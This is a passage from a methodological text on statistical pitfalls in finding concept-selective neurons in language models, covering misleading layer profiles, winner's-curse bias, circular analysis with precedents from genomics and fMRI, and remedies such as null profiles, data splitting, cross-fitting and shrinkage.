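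## Comparing the share of significant neurons across layers

After setting a threshold, researchers often count the neurons that pass it in each layer and plot the counts or shares against depth, which gives a layer profile. They usually take a peak to mean that the model represents the concept in those layers. Li and colleagues, for example, used the depth of the time neurons they found to argue that time is an abstract feature.

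The share of a layer's neurons that pass a significance test depends on how many are tuned, but also on how noisy the activations are, how many inputs the researcher used and how the selection rule treats different layers. Two layers with the same number of tuned neurons can therefore have very different numbers of significant ones.

### Equal shares, unequal counts

Suppose 20% of the neurons in each of two layers are tuned to a concept, and the concept changes their average activation by the same amount in both layers. But activations in the second layer vary twice as much for unrelated reasons, such as the topic of the text. Cohen's d divides the change in average activation by that variation, so the tuned neurons have a d of 0.5 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second.

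With 100 inputs per group and a threshold of 0.05, a t-test detects about 94% of the tuned neurons in the first layer and 42% in the second. In both layers, 20% of the neurons are tuned, and 5% of the others pass by chance. The share of neurons that pass is therefore about 23% in the first layer (0.2 × 94% + 0.8 × 5%) and about 12% in the second (0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 5%). The second layer's share would match the first's only if 48% of its neurons were tuned.

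| Selection rule | Inputs per group | First layer (d = 0.5) | Second layer (d = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 100 | 23% | 12% |
| Bonferroni for 348,160 neurons | 100 | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| p < 0.05 | 400 | 24% | 23% |
| Measured d above 0.4 | 400 | 18% | 0.3% |

Correcting for multiple tests makes the profile more misleading. If each layer has 10,240 neurons, about 70 pass the Bonferroni threshold in the first layer and usually none in the second. A researcher could easily conclude that the concept is absent from the second layer, even though about 2,000 neurons there respond to it.

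Using 400 inputs per group nearly removes the problem at p < 0.05. A larger sample doesn't help if the rule is a minimum effect size, such as Li and colleagues' requirement of a d above 2, because more data only makes it more certain that the second layer's neurons are below the threshold. Very large samples also make p-values less useful, because almost every neuron in every layer becomes significant.

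The second layer differs from the first in that each of its tuned neurons is less informative about the concept. To show this difference, a researcher should plot effect sizes by layer instead of counts of significant neurons.

### Other ways to get a false profile

Selecting a fixed percentage of neurons from each layer produces the same share in every layer, regardless of the model. If a researcher keeps the top 1% of neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, every layer will have 102, even if the labels are random.

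With a single cut-off for the whole model, the profile can vary, but small differences between layers turn into large differences in counts. Suppose the scores in two layers follow bell curves with the same average, but one layer's standard deviation is 20% larger. A cut-off three standard deviations above the average in the narrower layer will select 4.6 times as many neurons from the wider one. If the rule also fixes the total, such as the top 1,000, a layer can lose selected neurons just because another layer's scores went up.

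A layer's share of significant neurons depends on whether the total includes silent neurons, which output zero on every text in the sample and so cannot pass the test. Neurons can be silent because some activation functions output exactly zero for any negative input. If half of a layer's neurons are silent and 20% of the rest pass, the share is 10% of all neurons. Either percentage is valid, but a comparison between layers has to use the same one throughout. Most recent models use smoother functions that rarely give exactly zero, so researchers have to decide what counts as silent, and this decision can change how the share varies across layers.

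Differences in activation scale between layers affect only some scores. Doubling all of a neuron's activations leaves its t, d and average precision unchanged, but it doubles a raw difference in activation. It also makes an L1 probe more likely to select the neuron if the researcher hasn't standardised the data. If activations grow with depth, raw differences and unstandardised L1 probes will favour later layers even when a concept is spread evenly across layers.

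*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested how much activation scale affects selection. The paper replaced its usual score, the overlap between languages' activation distributions, with the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far one distribution would have to shift to match another, so it grows with the scale of the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the new score selected 5,603 single-language neurons instead of 2,972 and ranked those with the most variable activations first. After the paper cut the new list to 2,972 neurons, interfering with them harmed performance in the target languages about half as much as interfering with the original 2,972.

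Correlation between neurons makes the number that pass by chance much less predictable, though it doesn't change the average. If a researcher assigns labels at random and keeps the top 1,000 neurons of a 32-layer model, each layer will have about 31 on average. With independent neurons, the standard deviation would be between 5 and 6. If neurons came in groups of 50 near-duplicates, it would be about 39, so some layers would have none and others 100 or more. Neighbouring layers also read similar information from the residual stream, so a chance peak can extend over several layers and look like a band.

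### Two bands of personality neurons

The 1,000 neurons that Harada and Hamada selected for each Big Five trait were concentrated in layers 6–11 and 16–19 of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B. They suggested that the model has at least two functionally distinct stages, one that organises personality cues into selective neurons and a later one that reuses them.

Differences in scale can't have produced the bands, because they don't affect average precision. But the rule keeps only about one neuron in 460, so the selection can be sensitive to slight differences in noise between layers. The scores also come from only 60 statements, so chance and correlations between neurons could affect the pattern. Repeating the selection with shuffled trait labels would show how often two bands appear by chance. Without that comparison, the claim of two stages is speculative.

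Neurons for the trait Agreeableness were common in the earliest layers, while those for Negative Emotionality and Open-Mindedness were sparse there and became more common in later layers. Harada and Hamada thought the early Agreeableness neurons were consistent with an effect of instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, because it rewards cooperative answers. But they studied only instruction-tuned models, so they did not test whether the same pattern appears without that training, which would count against the explanation. Alternatively, the statements about Agreeableness may use more distinctive words, which early layers could detect easily.

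Selective neurons and decodable information were distributed differently across layers. A linear probe's accuracy rose sharply in the early layers, levelled off about a fifth of the way through each model and stayed high to the end. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so later layers can keep information about a trait even if few of their neurons are selective for it. At best, the bands show where single neurons align with the traits, and the model could represent the traits in many other layers.

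### Language neurons with similar profiles and different members

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* gives the most detailed counts of language neurons. It compares its overlap rule with LAPE, which scores neurons by how often they are active in each language, and reports that the neurons selected by both rules are concentrated in early and late layers.

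In Llama-3.1-8B, the U-shaped distribution is heavily weighted toward the last layers. The last six of the 32 layers contain 58% of the LAPE neurons and 73% of the single-language neurons chosen by overlap, while the first four contain 3% and 4%, mostly in layer 3. The early peak is clearer in SmolLM3-3B, where the first five of 36 layers contain about 12% of the neurons under either rule.

The two rules have similar profiles but select mostly different neurons.

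| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | LAPE | Overlap rule | Selected by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 22 | 1 |
| 3 | 90 | 91 | 34 |
| 28 | 691 | 504 | 176 |
| 31 | 177 | 223 | 25 |
| All 32 layers | 4,587 | 2,972 | 989 |

The two sets of counts have a correlation of 0.90 across the 32 layers, but only 989 neurons are on both lists, or 15% of the neurons on either list. That overlap is far more than chance would produce. In layer 3, for example, two random sets of about 90 neurons would usually share at most one. Even so, agreement between two layer profiles is weak evidence that the rules select the same neurons, or that either list is complete.

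Part of the LAPE profile could come from how often neurons are active overall. On average, neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are positive on 38% of tokens in layer 0, 16% in layer 17 and 48% in layer 31. LAPE uses the same minimum activation probability for every layer, so neurons in the middle layers are much less likely to reach it, whether or not they distinguish languages. This difference alone would produce a U-shape.

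This can't be the whole explanation. Neurons in the first three layers are also active fairly often, yet LAPE selected only 56 there. The overlap rule ignores whether activations are positive, and the neurons it selects are even more concentrated in the late layers. So the late peak is probably real, at least for single neurons that distinguish these seven languages. It is also plausible, because the last layers have to prepare a word in a particular language.

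The profile for a single language can depend heavily on how a rule handles neurons shared between languages. The overlap rule assigned 27 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to Chinese alone and another 376 to groups of languages that include Chinese, most often Chinese and Japanese. A profile based on the 27 alone would average less than one neuron per layer. Including the shared neurons would also change the profile's shape, because they were rare in the first layers and became more common with depth.

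### The same profile for different concepts

In *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026) applied LAPE to ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian. They gave it parallel sentences in eight other languages and looked for selective units among the 768 outputs of each of its 12 layers. The units for language, grammatical gender and grammatical case (which marks a noun's role in the sentence) were all concentrated in layer 2 and the top layers.

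If three concepts have nearly the same profile, the profile may reflect the model or the selection rule more than any of the concepts. All three searches may also have found units that respond to particular languages, because case and gender differ between languages. For instance, German and Russian have neuter nouns and French doesn't, so a unit that responds to Russian text could appear selective for neuter gender. Repeating the searches within a single language would rule this out.

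LAPE assigned no units to English, French, German or Turkish, although probes recovered a moderate amount of information about whether a token was English and some about the other three. Basirat and colleagues warn that a low count doesn't mean the model lacks the information, since it may be spread over units that also respond to other languages. Their rule also discards rarely active units, so a language can have no assigned units in any layer even though the model partly recognises it.

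### Theory-of-mind localizers

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. In 2023, Jamali and colleagues reported that language models' internal representations carried information about whether a belief was true or false, using materials designed for single-neuron recordings in people. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) write in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that this could be read as suggestive evidence of a parallel with the human brain. But even if models and brains encode similar information, that doesn't show they encode it in comparable places, because a transformer's layers have no obvious counterparts among brain regions.

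*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) looked for theory-of-mind units in 20 models. It used localizers, sets of matched inputs that do or don't require the ability being studied. Neuroscientists use localizers to find brain regions, and other researchers had already adapted the method to find units involved in language. One localizer contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or schedules. Others covered economic games, moral responsibility and what a speaker intends to communicate. GPT-5 generated 100 new stories for each condition from materials that had worked in brain-imaging studies.

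For each unit, they ran a t-test at the last token before the answer and corrected for multiple comparisons. If more than 1% of a model's units passed, they kept only the 1% with the strongest effects. The height of a profile therefore doesn't measure how much of a model responds to theory of mind, because any localizer with enough significant units selects exactly 1%.

In the Qwen-2.5 models that Tsvilodub and colleagues discuss in most detail, the localizer for false beliefs selected units in the middle and late layers, while the one for communicative intent selected units mostly in the last layers. They concluded that different localizers may identify different subnetworks. But the tasks also differed in format. For communicative intent, the model had to judge whether a remark was literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, and for the other tasks it completed a sentence with one of two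 options. The correct label for the remark presumably differed between the target and control stories, so the localizer could have selected late units that help produce the answer word but don't represent anyone's intentions.

Their units were residual-stream coordinates, which makes the profile harder to interpret. A coordinate that distinguishes the stories in one layer will often do so in the next, so a broad peak could come from a signal that the model computed once and carried forward.

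To check robustness, they repeated the analysis on ten different splits of the stories, each time selecting units on 90% of the stories and testing whether their activity differed between conditions in the remaining 10%. The difference was significant in at least eight of the ten splits for the localizers that compared all target stories with all control stories. It was significant in five to seven splits for some stricter localizers, which required a unit to distinguish every type of target story from every type of control story.

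Passing this test is good evidence that the selected units respond to new stories of the same kind. But it doesn't test the layer profile, because the units could pass whichever layers they were in. Comparing profiles across the ten splits wouldn't help much, since any two selections share eight ninths of their stories. A better check would be to split the stories in half, repeat the selection in each half and compare the profiles.

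### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often report only the layer with the highest score, which is another selection from many candidates. If 32 layers have independent scores and none is related to the concept, the highest score will average about 2.07 standard deviations above zero. With a threshold of 0.05 and no correction, at least one layer will pass about 81% of the time.

Picking the best layer also inflates its score when every layer contains the information. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% in all 32 layers and the researcher tests it on 60 statements. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so if errors were independent across layers, the best layer would score about 90% on average. In practice, probes in different layers tend to misclassify the same statements. With a correlation of 0.8 between layers' errors, the best layer would average about 85%.

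Harada and Hamada intervened in layer 16 because their probe was most accurate there, on the same 60 statements they used throughout. Accuracy was similar across most of the model's layers, so one or two statements could have decided which layer ranked first. The high accuracy is probably real in many layers, but there is little reason to treat layer 16 as special. When they intervened only on layer 16's neurons, the model's generated labels almost never changed to the target trait. The fit Li and colleagues reported for their time neurons also comes from the best layer.

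The simplest remedy is to report every layer. If a study needs one layer, researchers can choose it on some of the inputs and measure its share of significant neurons on the rest. They should also repeat the choice on different subsets. If layer 16 has the highest share in 30% of them and its neighbours do in most of the others, the data support a range of layers rather than a single one.

### Estimating the share of tuned neurons

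A researcher can estimate how many neurons are tuned without identifying which ones. For unrelated neurons, valid p-values from a t-test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half are above 0.5. Tuned neurons mostly have small p-values. A researcher can therefore estimate the share of unrelated neurons by doubling the share of all p-values above 0.5, and subtract the result from 1 to estimate the share of tuned neurons.

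In the first layer of the earlier example, about 40.0% of the p-values would be above 0.5, which gives an estimate of 20% tuned neurons. In the second, about 42.6% would be, which gives 15%. The true share is 20% in both layers. The estimate for the second, noisier layer is too low because about one in eight of its tuned neurons has a p-value above 0.5. Still, these estimates are much closer to the truth than 23% and 12%. With 400 inputs per group, both would be about 20%.

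This method needs p-values for all the neurons, including those that were not significant. It fails if the p-values are wrong, for example because the test treated tokens from the same text as independent. When neurons are strongly correlated, the estimate can vary a lot between samples, so it needs an uncertainty interval.

### Null profiles

A null profile shows how the counts would be distributed across layers if activations were unrelated to the labels. The easiest way to produce one is to shuffle the labels, repeat the whole selection and count the selected neurons in each layer, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. To claim a peak in some layer, the researcher should compare the highest real count with the highest count from each shuffle, as in the permutation test on the largest score. To claim a peak across a band of adjacent layers, the researcher should compare the highest real total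 for any band of that width with the highest such total from each shuffle.

Shuffled labels are again an easy baseline to beat, so the researcher also needs profiles for unrelated properties, such as sentence length or a pseudo-concept. If the shares of significant neurons for language, case and sentence length all peak in layer 2, the peak isn't specific to language.

A claim about what the model learned requires comparing its profile with that of an untrained or partly trained version, which can also vary across layers. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, show why this comparison matters, using an experiment that measured probe accuracy rather than counting neurons. They trained probes to identify a text's language from each layer of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, at different points in its training.

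After 1,000 training steps, the probes were accurate in every layer. After 400,000, accuracy in the first layer had fallen to 57%. Across the layers, it rose until layer 5, declined until layer 14 and then recovered to about the level seen after 1,000 steps. The last layers had retained information that became harder to extract from earlier layers, but someone who saw only the final profile could easily conclude that they had newly developed a representation of language. Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that the middle layers came to represent meaning in a way that depends less on the language.

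### Intervals and differences between layers

The confidence interval for a layer's share of significant neurons should reflect how much that share could vary with the choice of input texts. The usual formula treats the neurons as the sample instead. For a share of 23% among 10,240 neurons, it gives a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points. This is very misleading, because the researcher measured every neuron in the layer, and different texts could change many of their scores at once.

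The researcher should resample the inputs, keeping each text intact and matched pairs together, and recalculate the whole profile each time.

The ordinary bootstrap, which draws inputs with replacement, works badly for counts of significant neurons. Each new sample adds random variation to scores that already contain some from the original sample, and repeated inputs make the data look more informative than they are. At a threshold of 0.05, about 17% of unrelated neurons would pass in a typical bootstrap sample, compared with 5% in the original data. Drawing random halves of the inputs without replacement works better. The counts will usually be lower because the samples are smaller, but for many statistics the spread between halves is close to the standard error for the full sample.

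A researcher who claims that one layer has a larger share of tuned neurons than another should test the difference between the two shares. Finding a significant effect in layer 10 and none in layer 20 isn't enough, because the p-values could be 0.04 and 0.06. It is better to calculate the difference in every resample and check whether its interval excludes zero. This can also detect a difference when the layers' separate intervals overlap. If each share has a standard error of 3 points and the two have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is about 1.9 points, compared with 4.2 if they were independent.

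Testing two effects separately can give a very different result from testing the difference between them directly. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* removed neurons selective for Chinese and neurons selective for English, and measured the damage to both languages. When tested separately, both effects were significantly selective in only 5 of 17 models. A direct test of whether the damage depended on matching the neurons to the language was significant in all 17.

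A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, so the researcher should choose the comparison in advance or correct for all 496. A single summary, such as the average depth of the tuned neurons, avoids most of these choices. With an interval from resampled inputs, it can show whether one concept tends to appear later than another. But the average would not show whether the tuned neurons fall in two separate bands of layers. Any bias in the counts also biases the average, so the researcher should calculate it from the estimated shares of tuned neurons and compare it with the same figure for unrelated concepts.

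## Measuring selected neurons on the data that selected them

After choosing neurons, researchers usually report how selective the neurons are, for example by giving their average d or plotting their activations. If researchers measure selectivity on the same inputs they used to choose the neurons, they will usually overestimate it. This is the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest-scoring candidates to score above their true values. It happens even if every chosen neuron is tuned to the concept and passed a properly corrected threshold.

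### The size of the winner's curse

A neuron's measured d is the sum of its true d, which a researcher would find with unlimited inputs, and an error that depends on which inputs were sampled. The errors average zero over all neurons, but they average above zero over the neurons with the highest measured d, because a positive error makes a neuron more likely to be in that group. Measuring the selected neurons on new inputs gives new errors, which average zero for these neurons too.

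With n inputs per group, the standard error of d is about √(2/n) when the true d is small, so with 50 inputs per group it is 0.2. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 neurons that have no relation to the concept. Their measured d values roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of 10,000 such values is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the best neuron has a d of about 0.77. The top 1% have an average d of about 0.53. On new inputs, the same neurons would have an average d of about zero. Among the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, the best unrelated neuron would have a d above 0.9 on the inputs used to select it.

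Now suppose that the neurons differ in how selective they really are. If their true d values follow a bell curve around zero with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², then

expected true d = measured d × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between neurons. If real differences and measurement noise contribute equally to that variance, the expected true d is half the measured one.

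Searching more neurons produces higher measured scores, but the formula does not include the number of neurons searched. Under these assumptions, a neuron with a measured d of 1 has an expected true d of 0.5 whether it was the best of 100 or of 100,000.

The table shows the best of 10,000 neurons for different sample sizes. In the last two columns, the true d values have a standard deviation of 0.2.

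| Inputs per group | Measured d of the best neuron, none tuned | Measured d of the best neuron, true values vary | Its expected true d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.77 | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

More inputs bring the measured score closer to the truth, and they also lead the researcher to a better neuron.

A stricter threshold increases the exaggeration. With 50 inputs per group, a neuron in Gemma 3 4B needs a measured d of about 1.1 to pass the Bonferroni threshold. A neuron with a true d of 0.5 can therefore pass only if its measured d is more than twice that.

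### Genes and brain scans

Other fields had this problem long before researchers searched language models for neurons. In the early 2000s, researchers tried to diagnose cancer from the activity of thousands of genes in fewer than a hundred tissue samples. Some reported almost perfect classifiers that used only two or three genes.

Researchers often assessed gene-expression classifiers by cross-validation, which divides the samples into several parts, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. But they had already chosen the genes using all the samples, including those in the test set. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, instead repeated the gene selection in each round, using only that round's training samples. For 62 colon samples, choosing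 the genes beforehand gave an error rate of 6.5% with three genes, while choosing them within each round gave about 15%, even with eight or more genes. For 72 leukaemia samples, the error rate rose from zero to about 5%.

When Ambroise and McLachlan removed six colon samples with doubtful labels, the estimated selection bias almost disappeared. They pointed out that any classifier looks good once the difficult cases are gone. The H-Neurons study similarly kept only questions that the model answered always correctly or always wrongly. This probably reduced the selection bias, but the reported accuracy therefore doesn't apply to ordinary questions.

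Selecting neurons on all the data can even produce near-perfect accuracy from pure noise. Suppose we choose the 100 neurons with the highest d on all 100 inputs, again from the 10,000 unrelated neurons, and add up their activations for each input. If the neurons are independent, the totals for the two groups differ by about 5.3 standard deviations, so a threshold halfway between them classifies more than 99% of the inputs correctly. Setting aside 20 inputs as a test set after choosing the neurons hardly changes the accuracy, because we used those inputs to choose the neurons, but accuracy on new inputs is 50%. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification* describes an experiment in which this bias produced perfect classification of fake data, and Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give a similar demonstration in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*.

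Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed the same problem in functional MRI in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They selected voxels using all the scans, then trained a classifier on half of them and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to about 75% for the type of object and to chance for the task.

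They also simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, controlling the family-wise error rate, and then compared A with B in the same data. The difference was significant at 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, when about five would be expected by chance. Selecting for a strong response to A favours voxels whose measured response to A is higher than their true response. In a language model, choosing neurons that respond more to French than to English could similarly make them look more responsive to French than to Spanish.

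Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them (42%) and couldn't tell for another 20. They didn't conclude that those papers' main claims were wrong, because the affected analysis wasn't always essential and they couldn't measure how large the distortion was.

In the same year, Vul and colleagues drew attention to suspiciously high correlations between brain activity and behaviour. *The Failure of Blobology* mentions one such correlation, with the speed at which people walked out of the scanner room. With 16 participants, a voxel needs a correlation of at least 0.74 to be significant at p < 0.001, so a researcher who reports the average correlation of the significant voxels will always report a high one.

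Double dipping can also make an unchanged group of neurons appear to change. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who divide biological neurons by their activity before a treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were quiet only by chance in the first measurement. The same could happen when researchers pick the most selective neurons in a language model and measure them on new inputs after fine-tuning. The neurons' d would fall even if fine-tuning had no effect on them.

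### Selectivity in a language model before and after a split

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, an August 2026 audit of 17 models, directly measures the drop in language-model neurons. The researchers chose neurons on one set of inputs and scored them on another. They measured selectivity with d', which, like Cohen's d, is a difference between averages in units of the spread. In one model, single-neuron d' was about 6 on the inputs used for selection and about 2 on the others.

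The value of d' fell by two thirds, from 6 to 2, though the paper describes this as roughly halving. For two bell curves with equal spread, a threshold halfway between their averages would classify about 99.9% of inputs correctly at a d' of 6 and about 84% at a d' of 2. Several concepts also scored below the pseudo-concept baseline on the new inputs.

A d' of 6 is less impressive if the sample is small. With six inputs on each side, the best of 348,160 unrelated neurons would typically have a d above 5. The paper reports the drop in one sentence, without naming the model or giving a sample size or confidence interval, so the size of the drop may not be typical. Some strong single-neuron results clearly hold up when the data is split. In the same audit, the best neuron for numbers still had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.98 with the number on new inputs, depending on the model.

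### The grammar neurons

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (November 2025) uses some data twice and keeps other data separate, so some of its conclusions are more reliable than others. The researchers searched Llama 3 8B for neurons that are important for predicting nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They used 4,800 unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus, a collection of English texts. The next word was a noun in 2,000 of them, a verb in 2,000, an adjective in 500 and an adverb in 300. The researchers chose neurons on half of the sentences and used the other half to train and test a classifier.

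For each sentence in the first half, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the prediction. Their method, integrated gradients, raises a neuron's value from zero to its actual level in small steps and adds up the estimated effects on the prediction. In every layer, they marked the 5% of neurons with the largest contributions to each sentence. For each part of speech, they kept the 100 neurons marked most often. The lists for the last layer contained 202 different neurons, since many were on more than one list.

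Next, they used a chi-squared test to check whether they had marked each neuron more often for some parts of speech than for others. The test sums (O − E)²/E over the four parts of speech, where O is the number of sentences in which they marked the neuron and E is the number expected if the part of speech made no difference. In the last layer, 97 of the 202 neurons had p < 0.05.

These p-values are not valid because the test uses the same counts that put the neurons on the lists. A neuron can get onto the adverb list because, by chance, it was marked in unusually many of the 150 adverb sentences, and the test then treats that excess as evidence. If every neuron had the same 5% chance of being marked in every sentence, about half of the listed neurons would pass the test, when only 5% should. The actual bias is probably smaller, because neurons differ a lot in how often they are important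 and many of the listed ones are important for several parts of speech.

The test also errs in the other direction. A second version of the test also counts the sentences in which a neuron was not marked. The statistic the researchers used equals the second version's statistic multiplied by 1 − q, where q is the share of sentences in which the neuron was marked. For a neuron marked in half of the sentences, the first statistic is therefore half the second, which makes the first version harder to pass. This is why the first version kept 97 neurons in the last layer and the second kept 177. Neither number is a good estimate of how many neurons in that layer are involved in grammar.

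The classifier avoids double dipping because it uses the half of the sentences that wasn't used to select the neurons. For each sentence, it took as input which of the 97 neurons were among the top 5% and predicted the part of speech of the next word. It was right 91% of the time on test sentences, compared with 42% for always guessing "noun", and luck in choosing the neurons can't explain that result.

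The researchers did not train the classifier on random neurons for comparison, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the 97 chosen neurons are special. In Fan and colleagues' tests on BERT, 100 random units identified parts of speech with an accuracy of 0.92. A fair comparison would use random neurons that are in the top 5% about as often as the chosen ones, since a neuron that is almost never in the top 5% gives the classifier almost no information.

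More seriously, the classifier's inputs may contain the answer. According to the paper's formulas, a neuron's contribution is its effect on the probability of the next word's category. If the next word was a noun, the researchers would therefore have calculated which neurons make a noun more likely, then asked the classifier to work out from those neurons that the word was a noun. Even if they used the model's predicted word instead of the correct label, the contributions would depend on that word as well as on the neurons' activations. The accuracy therefore doesn't show that activations alone reveal the part of speech. Testing the classifier on activations would show whether they do.

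The sentences were also unusually easy. The researchers kept a sentence only if the next word had the same part of speech in the original text and in all ten completions written by GPT-4o-mini. In many such sentences, the previous word alone may be enough to predict the part of speech, as "would" often is for a verb.

They also looked at the classifier's accuracy when choosing a version of the chi-squared test. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes using test data to choose between sets of features as a less severe mistake than selecting features on all the data. The effect is probably small here. With about 480 test sentences, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.3 percentage points, so picking the best of three equally good options would add only about one point to it.

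It's also unclear whether the chi-squared filter helped. The paper treats the unchanged accuracy after filtering as support for the filter. But in 31 of the 32 layers, its main table gives identical accuracies before and after filtering, on both training and test sentences. That would be surprising after removing half the neurons from some of those layers, so there may be a copying error.

In the ablation experiment, disabling all 5,228 selected neurons changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for an equal number of random neurons. This is good evidence that the selected neurons matter more than typical ones, but it doesn't show that they are specific to grammar, because the researchers first selected them for their large contributions to predictions.

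### Splitting the data

The simplest way to avoid the winner's curse is to divide the inputs into two samples, choose neurons using one, and measure them on the other. The errors in the second sample had no influence on the choice, so the measured effects are right on average. The researcher also has far fewer tests to correct for. Testing 100 selected neurons instead of every neuron in Gemma 3 4B lowers the Bonferroni threshold from a t of about 5.3 to about 3.5.

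Holding out data for evaluation weakens the search. If half of 100 inputs per group go to the evaluation sample, a test at the 0.05 level detects about 70% of neurons with a d of 0.5, down from 94%. Researchers who can write or collect more sentences can easily offset this loss. Offsetting it is much harder with a fixed questionnaire like Harada and Hamada's, where a split would leave about six statements per trait in each half.

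If the researcher also uses the evaluation sample to pick the ten best neurons from the 100, or the best of several methods, the winner's curse will inflate the scores of those picked, and an unbiased estimate needs a new sample. The best of 20 equally good methods, for example, will score about 1.9 standard errors too high on average.

Cross-fitting uses every input for both selection and measurement, but never for both in the same round. The researcher chooses neurons on half A and measures them on half B, then does the reverse and averages the two results. The audit of 17 models used a version of this method to choose the layer and strength of an intervention. The researchers divided 24 concepts into four groups, chose the settings on three groups and measured the effect on the fourth. They repeated this until they had measured the effect on every group.

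The two halves usually produce different lists, so the average describes how well the selection method works, not how selective any particular list of neurons is. Ambroise and McLachlan warned that the genes chosen in one round of cross-validation may include only a few from the original list.

If the researcher also has to choose a penalty, a layer or the number of neurons, they can use nested cross-validation. They set aside each part of the data in turn, make all these choices by cross-validation within the rest, and only then test the result on the part they set aside. With ten outer parts, ten inner parts and 20 possible penalties, this requires fitting at least 2,000 probes. But the language model only has to process each input once, so this is often practical.

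*Enhancing Interpretability of Gene Signatures with Prior Biological Knowledge* used this procedure and made a final list of the genes that appeared on at least a minimum number of the separate lists. This is also a sensible way to find stable neurons. But every input then helps form the final list, so measuring the list's accuracy requires new data.

### Corrections that keep all the data

Shrinkage reduces each measured d to its expected true value with the formula given earlier. The researcher can estimate the fraction in that formula, which is the share of the variance that comes from true differences, from the whole set of scores. For example, if the measured values have a variance of 0.08 and the standard error is 0.2, errors contribute 0.04 and true differences contribute the other 0.04, so the fraction is one half. A neuron with a measured d of 1.09 then gets a corrected d of about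 0.54.

This works badly if a few neurons are strongly tuned and the rest are not tuned. Suppose 1% of neurons have true d values with a standard deviation of 1 and the others have a true d of zero. The true variance across all neurons is only 0.01, so with a standard error of 0.2 the formula would reduce a measured d of 2 to 0.4. But an untuned neuron would almost never reach 2, so this one is almost certainly tuned, and its expected true d is about 1.92. A shrinkage method that allows for two groups of neurons would get this right if its assumptions about the groups are realistic.

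Another approach is to calculate p-values that take the selection into account. Suppose a researcher keeps only neurons with a d above 0.8, the standard error is 0.2, and one neuron has a d of 0.85. Its usual one-sided p-value is about 0.00001. But the researcher would never have reported a neuron below 0.8, so the corrected p-value compares it only with unrelated neurons that pass the cut-off. About 34% of those would reach 0.85, which gives a corrected p-value of about 0.34. A neuron with a d of 1.2 would still be highly significant, with a corrected p-value of about 0.00003.

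These calculations are exact if the errors follow a bell curve of known width and the researcher can state the selection rule precisely. Statisticians have also derived versions for L1-penalised linear regression. The corrected confidence intervals can be extremely wide for neurons close to the cut-off. For the neuron with a d of 0.85, the corrected 95% interval runs from about −2.1 to 1.2, while the usual one runs from about 0.46 to 1.24. The correction fails if the researcher made any informal choices, such as looking at plots before deciding on the cut-off.

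A researcher can sometimes avoid the bias by choosing neurons without using the labels. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, studied this idea for recordings of brain activity, where researchers must choose a time window to analyse. Their "flattened average" pools the recordings from all conditions before the researcher picks the window. The equivalent for a language model would be to choose the neurons with the highest average activation over all inputs, then compare their activations on inputs with and without the concept.

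The way a researcher averages a neuron's activations can bias the test. Suppose there are 20 inputs with the concept and 80 without. If the researcher averages each group separately and then averages the two results, the smaller group has as much influence as the larger one but more random error. Neurons with a high combined average will therefore tend to have an average in the smaller group that is too high by chance, which makes them look selective for the concept. Averaging all 100 inputs together removes this bias if activations vary equally in both groups. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also warned that selecting by the sum of two conditions and testing their difference does not guarantee that the selection and the test are independent. Selecting neurons by their average activation would miss any that are rarely active, even if they respond only to the concept.

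### What a split can't fix

Splitting the data into one sample for selecting neurons and another for measuring them only protects against errors that differ between the two. If both contain sentences made from the same templates, neurons that respond to those templates in the first sample will also respond to them in the second.

Selection bias can remain large in held-out sentences if they share templates with the sentences used to select the neuron. Suppose a researcher has five sentence templates with the concept and five without, fills each with 100 different names, and half of the variation in each neuron's activation comes from the template. If the researcher uses a random half of the sentences to select the best of 10,000 neurons unrelated to the concept, that neuron would have a d of about 1.7 in that half and about the same in the other half. With new templates, its d would fall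 to about zero. The researcher should therefore keep all sentences from a template in the same sample, and use many more than five templates.

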